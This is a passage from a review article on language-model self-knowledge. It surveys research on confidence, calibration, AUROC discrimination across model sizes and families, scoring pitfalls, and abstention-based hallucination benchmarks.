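P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained to estimate P(IK) on questions without articles.

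Some other signals got worse with model size. Kadavath and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers varied across 200 attempts, assuming that more variation meant more uncertainty. On programming problems, the AUROC of this measure fell as models grew, because larger models could write many different programs that all worked. A falling AUROC can therefore mean that a measure no longer suits the model.

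### Knowing where one's knowledge ends

Kadavath and colleagues did not control which facts their models had learned. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* by inventing the facts. They created diaries of one to eight entries for fictional people and trained existing models further on them. Each entry was a separate document containing one to eight random details, such as "Time: Morning".

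They then asked the model to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry without error and then stopped. For 90% of the diarists, the training data also included this question with its answer, so that the model could learn the task. No document gave the number of entries for the diarists in the test. A model that didn't know where its knowledge of a person ended would stop too early or invent further entries.

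Small models recalled what looked like a random number of entries, and larger ones learned to recall the right number. The size at which this happened depended on the model family and on how many diarists the training data contained:

- In Meta's OPT family, the 7M model improved until it had 4,000 diarists to learn and then got worse, apparently because it had run out of capacity. The 125M model kept improving up to 64,000, the largest number tested.
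- In the Pythia family, from the research group EleutherAI, the ability appeared later. The 160M model did much worse than OPT's 125M model on the largest datasets.
- Google's Flan-T5 models showed no gain until 783M parameters, and then only on the two largest datasets.

With 32,000 diarists, the 125M OPT model answered 92% of test questions correctly, the 70M Pythia model 22%, and the smallest Flan-T5 model (80M) 13%. A model that memorised every entry perfectly but picked the number of entries at random would get 12.5% right, so the Flan-T5 result is about what we would expect without any self-knowledge.

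When Prato and colleagues put all of a person's entries into one document, every Flan-T5 model scored almost perfectly, and the other two families also did much better. The models could remember the entries but struggled to gather what they had learned from separate documents. Accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose from one to eight.

To find out why the families differed, Prato and colleagues retrained a small model from each family, starting from random weights. The Pythia model's score doubled to 46%, so its pretraining, rather than its architecture, had lowered its earlier score. The OPT model's score fell to 82%. The Flan-T5 model's score dropped only slightly, from 13% to 12%, which points to its architecture as the cause of its low score, though Prato and colleagues do not rule out poor training settings. Only about half of Flan-T5's parameters are in the part that writes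 the answer, and the rest are in the part that reads the question.

This is good evidence that very small models can lack a form of self-knowledge that somewhat larger ones have, and that it doesn't appear at any single size. It is weaker evidence about whether models can recognise their wrong answers. Prato and colleagues didn't measure the models' confidence, and a model could pass by learning one more fact about each person, which diary entry is their last. They accept that success with diaries doesn't show that a model can judge how much it knows about other topics.

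### A plateau from 7B to 72B?

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) covers a series of much larger models, though for a different purpose. It studies groups of AI agents that change their answers after seeing one another's. A change does harm when the original answer was right and can help only when it was wrong, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to detect whether the original answer was right. Hu measured how well signals such as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities can do this, using AUROC, a measure of discrimination.

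The series uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets: ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that tend to prompt answers based on common misconceptions. The table shows the main series alongside single-dataset results from elsewhere in the same paper.

| Model size | Main series | ARC | TruthfulQA |
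|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | near chance | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3B | not included | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 0.73–0.77 | – | – |
| 32B | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| 72B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

In the main series, scores jump from near chance at 1.5B to 0.78 at 7B, then stay between about 0.73 and 0.83. The other columns make the jump doubtful. In a separate comparison with 120 questions per dataset, the 1.5B model scored 0.72 and 0.73, well above chance. On TruthfulQA, the 1.5B and 3B models both did better than the 72B model. Hu does not explain the difference.

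The plateau is uncertain too, because the samples are too small to distinguish it from a slow rise or a slow fall. If a model gets half of 200 questions right, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC of 0.78 is roughly 0.06. The margin is at least 0.10 for the 72B model, because it got about 94% to 95% of the ARC questions right, which leaves only about ten errors per set of 200 to compare with the right answers. Hu ran the 72B test three times, which narrows the margin somewhat.

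*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family well suited to comparing sizes because EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order. Each model received the start of a sentence stating a fact about a film, song, city or football player, such as who directed a film. Before the model produced the answer, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to predict whether it knew the fact. The classifier's AUROC was 0.55 at 70M, 0.84 at 1.4B, 0.86 at 6.9B and 0.85 at 12B. In Google's Gemma 2 family, it was 0.90 at both 2B and 9B. The signal also appeared early in the training of the 1.4B Pythia model and soon levelled off.

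In the same experiment, Tamoyan and colleagues also compared the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. The classifier's advantage grew from zero at 70M to 3 points at 1.4B, 8 points at 6.9B and 12 points at 12B. Much of this growth reflects the falling share of forgotten facts. The 70M model had forgotten 82% of the facts in the test, so always guessing "forgotten" was already accurate and left little room for improvement. The 12B model had forgotten only 67%. AUROC is the better measure here because it does not depend on this share, and it hardly changed after 1.4B.

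Even so, these figures are not directly comparable with Hu's. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known if most of the correct tokens were among the model's 500 most probable, and as forgotten if most were in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary. They left out the facts in between. A model that ranked the right director 300th would name someone else, but the fact would still count as known. The classifier therefore detects whether a model has some trace of a fact, which is easier than detecting whether its answer will be right.

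### Do the remaining errors get harder to detect?

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reported in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* that discrimination falls with size. They trained models of 3.15M to 1.61B parameters from scratch on a database of facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Larger models that trained for longer made fewer errors, down to about 5% on facts in the training data. They then trained detectors to spot each model's errors. The most thorough kind started from the model itself and adjusted all its weights, which should give roughly the best result that self-criticism could achieve.

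The fewer errors a model made, the lower its detector scored. That fits the idea that learning removes the obvious errors first and leaves the convincing ones. But the score, the area under the precision-recall curve, also falls when errors become rare. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are errors. If only 5% are wrong, precision drops to 17%, even though the detector separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

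Hron and colleagues incorrectly state that their score does not depend on how common errors are, although they also list the imbalance between right and wrong answers as a limitation. Their result shows that users of a more accurate model would face more false alarms for each error caught. Without AUROC values, it doesn't show that larger models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

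*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) used the same kind of score on Microsoft's Phi-3 models at 3.8B, 7B and 13B parameters, and found that its detection method worked about equally well at all three sizes. The share of wrong answers didn't steadily rise or fall with model size, so it probably distorted this comparison less.

### Calibration without growth

Even very small models may be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers named Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%.

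Among base models that answered directly, without working through the problem first, calibration did not depend significantly on size. Even models with 1B parameters or fewer were very well calibrated. Calibration error also did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found otherwise on multiple-choice questions, and the format may explain the difference. To choose a letter, a model must match each letter to its option, and small models may do this badly even when their free-form answers are calibrated.

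Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result much as Kalai and colleagues do, arguing that pretraining tends to remove miscalibration because correcting it improves the model's predictions. They add the condition that the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. They tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution from the question alone. Models for which this was easy were better calibrated. For direct answers, small models can meet the condition as well as large ones.

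A model that knows few facts can be calibrated by spreading its guesses widely, so that it has low confidence in nearly everything. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that calibration takes less computation than accuracy. It also means that good calibration in a large model is weak evidence that its self-knowledge grew with its factual knowledge.

### Newer families disagree

Series that include newer models give no consistent direction. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and then to keep or withdraw each answer. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points. On the 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring, three families behaved in three different ways:

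| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B, 235B, 480B) | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Cacioli concludes that no single scaling rule holds for all families, but the evidence is limited. Each model took the test only once, and if a model got 20 of the 90 questions wrong, changing its decision about one wrong answer would move its score by 5 points. The largest Qwen model is a specialised coding model, so the models in that series differ in more than size. The score also depends on the threshold for withdrawing an answer, since a model that never withdraws one scores zero however well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

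*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROC directly and finds no consistent change with model size. In a pilot test on medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.64 for GPT-5-nano to 0.92 for the full GPT-5. In the older GPT-4.1 family, the smaller model scored higher, with 0.87 for nano and 0.79 for mini. Another model has no AUROC because it answered every question correctly, leaving no errors to compare.

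OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models come closer to a controlled comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave them programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. Some asked for things that theory rules out, and others named plausible-sounding but nonexistent software packages. Each model went along with 46% of the requests overall. The larger model went along with slightly fewer of the theoretically impossible requests (26% compared with 30%), but did no better on requests that named invented packages (80% compared with 79%).

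Larger models seem to have done better when general knowledge was enough to reveal the problem. But to reject an invented package, a model has to recognise that it hasn't learned a name that resembles many real ones. The test did not record confidence, so the models may have had low confidence in the invented names and written the code anyway.

### Where the rise ends

The rise in self-knowledge from very small models to larger ones is the best-supported part of the curve. Different methods found it in Pythia's internal activity, in the diary experiment and in Anthropic's models. It is less clear at what size the rise ends. Anthropic's models were still improving at 52B, while Tamoyan and colleagues found little gain after 1.4B and Hu found none after 7B.

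Part of the disagreement may come from measuring size in parameters. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Anthropic used in 2022. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training compute, and by that measure the 7B Qwen model may have used nearly three times as much as Anthropic's 52B model. If self-knowledge depends on training compute, it could follow the same curve in both series, rising and then flattening. The methods also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

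Large models could still be getting better at judging answers even if AUROC stays flat, since their remaining errors may also have become harder to spot. Having models of each size judge answers from every other size would separate these effects. Kadavath and colleagues did this, but Hu and Tamoyan and colleagues did not. Training may also change the level of the plateau. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training aimed at self-knowledge raised the AUROC of Qwen models of every size tested to about 0.75.

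These series cannot show whether the plateau extends to frontier models, the most capable ones available. The best-documented series end at 72B, and developers rarely disclose how large their frontier models are. Frontier models also gain much of their ability from post-training, including training on long chains of reasoning, and a size series either leaves out post-training or tries to hold it constant. Discrimination is also hard to measure on easy questions, because a model that gets 95% of them right makes too few errors. A series that reached the frontier would need questions that the largest model often gets wrong and the smallest sometimes gets right.

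## Surveys of stated confidence across many models

Surveys go beyond the size series by giving the same questions to many finished models from several companies and testing whether the more accurate models also give more reliable confidence estimates. Because these models differ in much besides size, a survey can show that accuracy and self-knowledge rise together, but not that one causes the other.

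### Chat models in 2024

In the early survey *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the token probability of the letter each model chose rather than the model's stated confidence.

Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, too weak to distinguish from zero with 14 models. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, did improve with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. GPT-4 Turbo got 87% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.86. Falcon 7B got 29% right, about what guessing would score, and had an AUROC of 0.52. Plaut and colleagues expected discrimination, but not calibration, to keep improving as models became more capable.

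The models at the two ends account for much of that correlation. A model that guesses has no knowledge with which to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so its AUROC will be close to 0.5. At the other end, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on both measures. Among the eight models with accuracies between 52% and 69%, AUROC does not rise with accuracy (the correlation, calculated from the published scores, is −0.12). Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was 17 points more accurate than Yi 6B but had a lower AUROC (0.62 compared with 0.67).

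Comparisons within model families were more consistent. The larger model had the higher AUROC in Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, though in Yi by only 0.01. Llama 3 8B roughly matched the older Llama 2 70B in accuracy (59% and 58%) and AUROC (0.71 and 0.69), with about a ninth of the parameters. In these models, at least, AUROC followed accuracy more closely than size.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, 2025) reports a much larger survey with less encouraging results. It tested 80 models with 0.6B to 671B parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Models with high accuracy did not always have reliable confidence, and good calibration did not guarantee good discrimination. Confidence expressed in ordinary words worked better than stated numbers or token probabilities.

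### Why calibration error falls on a hard exam

One leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, seems to contradict the finding that calibration does not improve with accuracy. Models answer 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects and state their confidence in each answer. Calibration error is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy over the confidence bins. Among the 53 entries that list both accuracy and calibration error, the correlation between the two is about −0.83. The least accurate model got 2.7% right with an error of 89 points, and the most accurate got 54.8% right with an error of 39.

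Most of this fall could happen without any change in how models assign confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, explain why with a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy *a* is lower than *q*, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

Suppose a model always states 90% confidence. If it gets 50% of the questions right, its calibration error is 40 points, and if it gets 80% right, the error is 10 points. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

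The Brier score has the same weakness. For this model it equals

$$q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

which falls from 0.41 to 0.17 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%.

The leaderboard figures also give an upper bound on each model's average confidence. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so it can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The table shows this bound for seven entries.

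| Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| 12.1% | 80 | 92% |
| 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| 46.5% | 20 | 67% |

A model that stated 92% confidence in every answer would have an error of 89 points at the lowest accuracy in the table and 37 points at the highest. The actual error at the highest accuracy is 39 points, so greater accuracy alone could explain the whole improvement between those two entries.

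It can't account for the last two rows, where models with 46.5% and 46.4% accuracy have errors of 20 and 51 points, respectively. The two know about the same amount by this measure, so the first must state much lower confidence on average. Scale AI's researchers noticed such a case in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had much lower errors than their predecessors. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the two models really were better calibrated in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*

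How the exam's organisers chose questions also affects the early scores. They considered a question only if several frontier models of the time had failed to answer it correctly, so the exam over-represents those models' errors, including confident ones. Later models were not used to filter the questions.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing models at equal accuracy, and they describe three ways to do it:

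- Keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Keep every question but change the weights. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, each right answer from the first counts as 0.625 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.5, which brings its weighted accuracy down to 50%.
- Have both models judge the same pool of answers, made up of one from each.

They applied these methods to small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, and to models with and without extended reasoning. Many apparent advantages in calibration shrank, and the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated. The first method has a drawback for studying whether self-knowledge improves with factual knowledge, because it discards every question that one model got right and the other got wrong, and those are the questions where the two differ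 in knowledge.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern occurs when confidence varies less than accuracy from task to task. A model's calibration error on a single benchmark therefore depends heavily on how hard that benchmark is for it.

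Even so, the most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, some of them unanswerable, and found that the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol decide whether texts contained particular kinds of error. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It was at least 90% confident in 88% of its decisions, and those included 69% of its mistakes. Its confidence was still of some use, because the less confident decisions were roughly three times as likely to be wrong, but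 a user who checked only those would have missed most of the mistakes.

### An atlas of 33 models

Calibration error can't show whether more knowledgeable models discriminate better between their right and wrong answers. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) measured this discrimination directly by asking 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects. Each model chose an option and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, without being told to reason first.

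Accuracy, calculated from the published error counts, ranged from 38.8% for Gemma 3 1B to 95.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. AUROC ranged from 0.498, about chance, for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Family | Models | Accuracy | AUROC, range | AUROC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 92–95% | 0.71–0.81 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 87–92% | 0.72–0.77 | 0.74 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
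| OpenAI | 5 | 65–90% | 0.58–0.80 | 0.70 |
| Google Gemini | 7 | 82–95% | 0.62–0.77 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | 4 | 86–93% | 0.62–0.75 | 0.67 |
| Google Gemma | 5 | 39–94% | 0.50–0.77 | 0.57 |

Across all 33 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.81, close to the figure Plaut and colleagues found two years earlier. As in their survey, much of the correlation comes from including weak models. Among the 20 most accurate models, which all got at least 89% right, it is about 0.42, which could be due to chance with so few models. Part of the drop is expected because these models' accuracies span such a narrow range. Still, models with similar accuracy can differ in AUROC. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got almost the same number of questions right, but their AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.73.

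OpenAI's models are the clearest exception to the overall pattern. GPT-5.4 got slightly more questions right than the open model gpt-oss-20B (89.5% against 88.1%), but its AUROC was only 0.65, compared with 0.79 for gpt-oss-20B. The larger open model, gpt-oss-120B, had an AUROC of 0.80, although Cacioli could use only 518 of its replies.

Differences in reasoning may explain part of this gap. The version of Qwen3 Next 80B that reasons at length before answering got 93% right with an AUROC of 0.75, while the other version got 86% right with an AUROC of 0.64. GPT-5.4 did worst on formal reasoning, which includes mathematics. It made 41 errors there, compared with 16 for gpt-oss-20B, perhaps because it did little reasoning before answering. Cacioli did not test this explanation.

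The atlas provides no sign that models discriminate better in the subjects they know best. Such a pattern might be expected if knowledge improved discrimination. Discrimination was best in applied professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (average AUROC 0.75), where average accuracy was lowest (83%). Average accuracy was highest in the humanities (92%), where the average AUROC was 0.69. Within models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across subject groups was 0.01. Many of these AUROCs are based on only a few errors, so noise could hide a weak link.

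Discrimination was worst in formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66 in each. Cacioli suggests that a professional question often depends on one specific fact, which a model either retrieves or doesn't, while a formal problem allows plausible steps towards a wrong answer. Tao found the opposite pattern, with better confidence on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks. The two surveys used different questions and prompts, so the effect of subject matter remains unclear.

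The ranking of models also depends on how one measures confidence. Cacioli had earlier tested 20 of the 33 models by having them keep or withdraw each answer. The correlation between the two sets of AUROCs was zero. Three Gemma 3 models passed a check on the quality of their keep-or-withdraw decisions, but their stated confidence on MMLU hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Doubting errors or no longer making them

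AUROC can rise between two generations of models because the newer model gives lower confidence on errors that the older one made confidently, or because it no longer makes them. To separate these explanations, Cacioli took the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence, counted how many the newer model got right, and measured how its confidence had changed on those it still got wrong.

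| Models | Confident errors by the older model | Now right | Change in confidence where still wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V3.2 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 → R1 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 | 0.73 → 0.77 |

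Cacioli attributes Gemma's gain mainly to fewer errors. Gemma 3 27B had been confident in nearly all its wrong answers, and Gemma 4 answered most of those questions correctly. Gemma 4 did not become much more cautious, since its average confidence was still 91% on the 32 questions that it got wrong and Gemma 3 had got right.

However, removing errors does not by itself raise AUROC. The effect depends on which errors are removed and which remain, as in the earlier example of blanks and near-misses. Gemma 4's confidence also rose from 94.8% to 97.2% on the errors it had corrected and fell slightly on those it had not. Even shifts this small can reorder answers near the top of the scale, so part of Gemma's gain may be a real improvement in ranking.

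Opus 4.5 was hardly more accurate than Opus 4.1, at 94.7% compared with 94.3%, but its AUROC was 0.09 higher. On the questions both models got wrong, average confidence fell from 89% for Opus 4.1 to 81% for Opus 4.5, a drop too consistent to be chance. This is good evidence that a model's discrimination can improve without a noticeable gain in accuracy.

It is less clear that Opus 4.5 had become better at recognising its own errors. Its confidence fell by almost the same amount on the questions it now answered correctly, from 86% to 78%. On these 80 difficult questions, it was therefore slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It seems to have learned to lower its confidence on difficult questions, which raises AUROC because most of its right answers are to easier questions.

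The gain did not continue with Opus 4.7, whose AUROC was about the same as Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.7 corrected 38% of Opus 4.5's confident errors but was just as confident in the rest. It also made new errors, so its overall accuracy did not change.

### How a scoring error produced an inverse relationship

Cacioli (2026) at first reported in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that the more accurate a model was, the less useful its confidence was for identifying its errors. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, for a total of 224,000 answers.

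Cacioli used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. The measure of its quality was

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, before anyone looks at the confidence. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A score of 0 means the confidence carries no information, and a score of 1 means it identifies every error. On these data, the measure ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC.

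On TriviaQA, the ranking by this measure was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy (a rank correlation of −1.00). A flaw in the scoring program may have contributed to this reversal, which the argument about near-misses had seemed to explain. The program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and rejected many correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. If the accepted answer was "Thomas Jefferson", a model that replied with a full sentence about Jefferson's presidency could be marked wrong. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's.

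Cacioli changed the program to accept any answer that contained an accepted name. The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after this change.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
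| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Mistral, the wordiest model, changed most. It had appeared to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence, but it moved to third on both measures. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0.00 on Natural Questions.

Four models were always too few to support the original claim. If accuracy and informativeness were unrelated, a rank correlation of −0.80 or lower would still occur one time in six. The correlation of −1.00 also depended on a 0.1-percentage-point difference in accuracy between Mistral and the Llama base model. Even the corrected scores contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers, 18% of those the new program still rejected were correct, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

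The two Llama models make a more useful comparison, because the Instruct version is the base model after post-training. It was 11 points more accurate on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.83 versus 0.85. On Natural Questions, its confidence was slightly more informative than the base model's. Post-training therefore had little consistent effect on discrimination in this pair. If each model gives only the more confident half of its TriviaQA answers, the base model's accuracy rises from 48% to 74% and the Instruct model's from 58% to 83%. The Instruct model is still more accurate, mainly because it was more accurate to begin with.

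Temperature also affects accuracy and discrimination differently. Higher temperatures made all four models less accurate, but the confidence of three of them stayed about as informative. Only the Llama base model's confidence became noticeably more informative as its accuracy fell.

A similar mistake affected the first version of the atlas. For 980 of the 1,500 questions, Cacioli's program could not find a confidence figure in gpt-oss-120B's reply and recorded 50 instead. The model's AUROC was 0.53, far below that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B, and Cacioli concluded that training methods mattered more than size. Without these 50s, the AUROC was 0.80, and Cacioli withdrew the conclusion.

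### Too few errors to measure

Surveys of leading models also record too few errors for precise estimates. Opus 4.6 made only 74 errors on the atlas's 1,500 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence appeared to separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance in natural science, but the model made only seven errors there. Cacioli also retested Zhipu's GLM-5 three months after the first run. On the 598 questions common to both runs, the model made 35 errors the first time and 38 the second, yet its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Many differences between leading models in the atlas are no larger than this change.

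*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* included a pilot test with 45 invented patients whose symptoms pointed, more or less clearly, to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. Each case appeared in three differently worded prompts, and 108 of the resulting 135 trials had a right answer. GPT-5.5 got all 108 right, so it has no AUROC, which can't be calculated without some wrong answers. The other models' scores are fragile because they depend on few errors. GPT-4.1 mini made four and GPT-5 made six, and some of these may be the same mistake repeated, since each case appeared three times.

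GPT-5.5 got a perfect score with an average confidence of 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 percentage points. Its confidence varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence, which suggests that its confidence was not arbitrary. But because the model made no errors, the test could not show whether it would have been less confident when it was wrong.

The most accurate model on Scale's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam still gets about 1,100 of the 2,500 questions wrong, which is enough errors to measure AUROC precisely. However, the leaderboard reports only accuracy and calibration error, which don't show whether the leading models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

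## Benchmarks that let a model decline to answer

Calibration error and AUROC require a confidence score for each answer. Several benchmarks avoid this requirement by letting models decline to answer, then counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals. These counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how confident a model must be before it answers, as well as on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

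### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one such benchmark and updates the results as new models appear. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the researchers kept those that were difficult for models from several companies. The models answer from memory, without searching the web.

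The prompt tells each model to answer only if it knows, because admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model then grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If a model replies that it isn't certain, that counts as declining.

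If a model gets *R* of *N* questions right and *W* wrong, its two main scores are:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{R - W}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N - R}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered partly. A model that gives 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 refusals on 100 questions has a net score of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%.

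When a benchmark weights right and wrong answers equally, a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't state this threshold, so a model that answers only when it is 90% confident follows the instruction just as well but scores lower.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

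### The first results

In November 2025, only three models had net scores above zero. The table shows four of the models tested. The last three columns are calculated from the rounded accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
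| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but its hallucination rate was three times as high. When the models did answer, they were wrong about equally often, 56% of the time for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku. Haiku made fewer errors overall because it answered fewer questions.

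GPT-5 could have matched Haiku's result without any self-knowledge. If it had declined questions at random until it answered as few as Haiku did, it would have got about 17% of all questions right and 21% wrong, almost exactly what Haiku got. Haiku knows fewer facts, so it probably needed some ability to tell which questions it would get right to do as well. We can't work out how much, because we don't know how many questions it would have got right if it had answered them all.

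Jackson and colleagues also compared the open models, whose sizes are public. Accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the net score followed size much less closely. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher net score than some models of similar or larger size. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B likewise beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less often. Artificial Analysis (June 2026) again reported a strong relationship between accuracy and size in open models.

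This is good evidence that larger models know more facts, but weak evidence that their self-knowledge lags behind. Developers use post-training to set different thresholds for answering, and those differences can hide any effect of size on how well a model tells what it knows from what it doesn't. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates in November 2025 were all from Anthropic, and they ranged from Haiku, its smallest type of model, to Opus, then its largest. Hallucination rates seemed to depend more on which company trained a model than on how much the model knew.

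### How learning can raise the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with a new version in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. These results do not include Gemini 4 Neon, which Google has since released.

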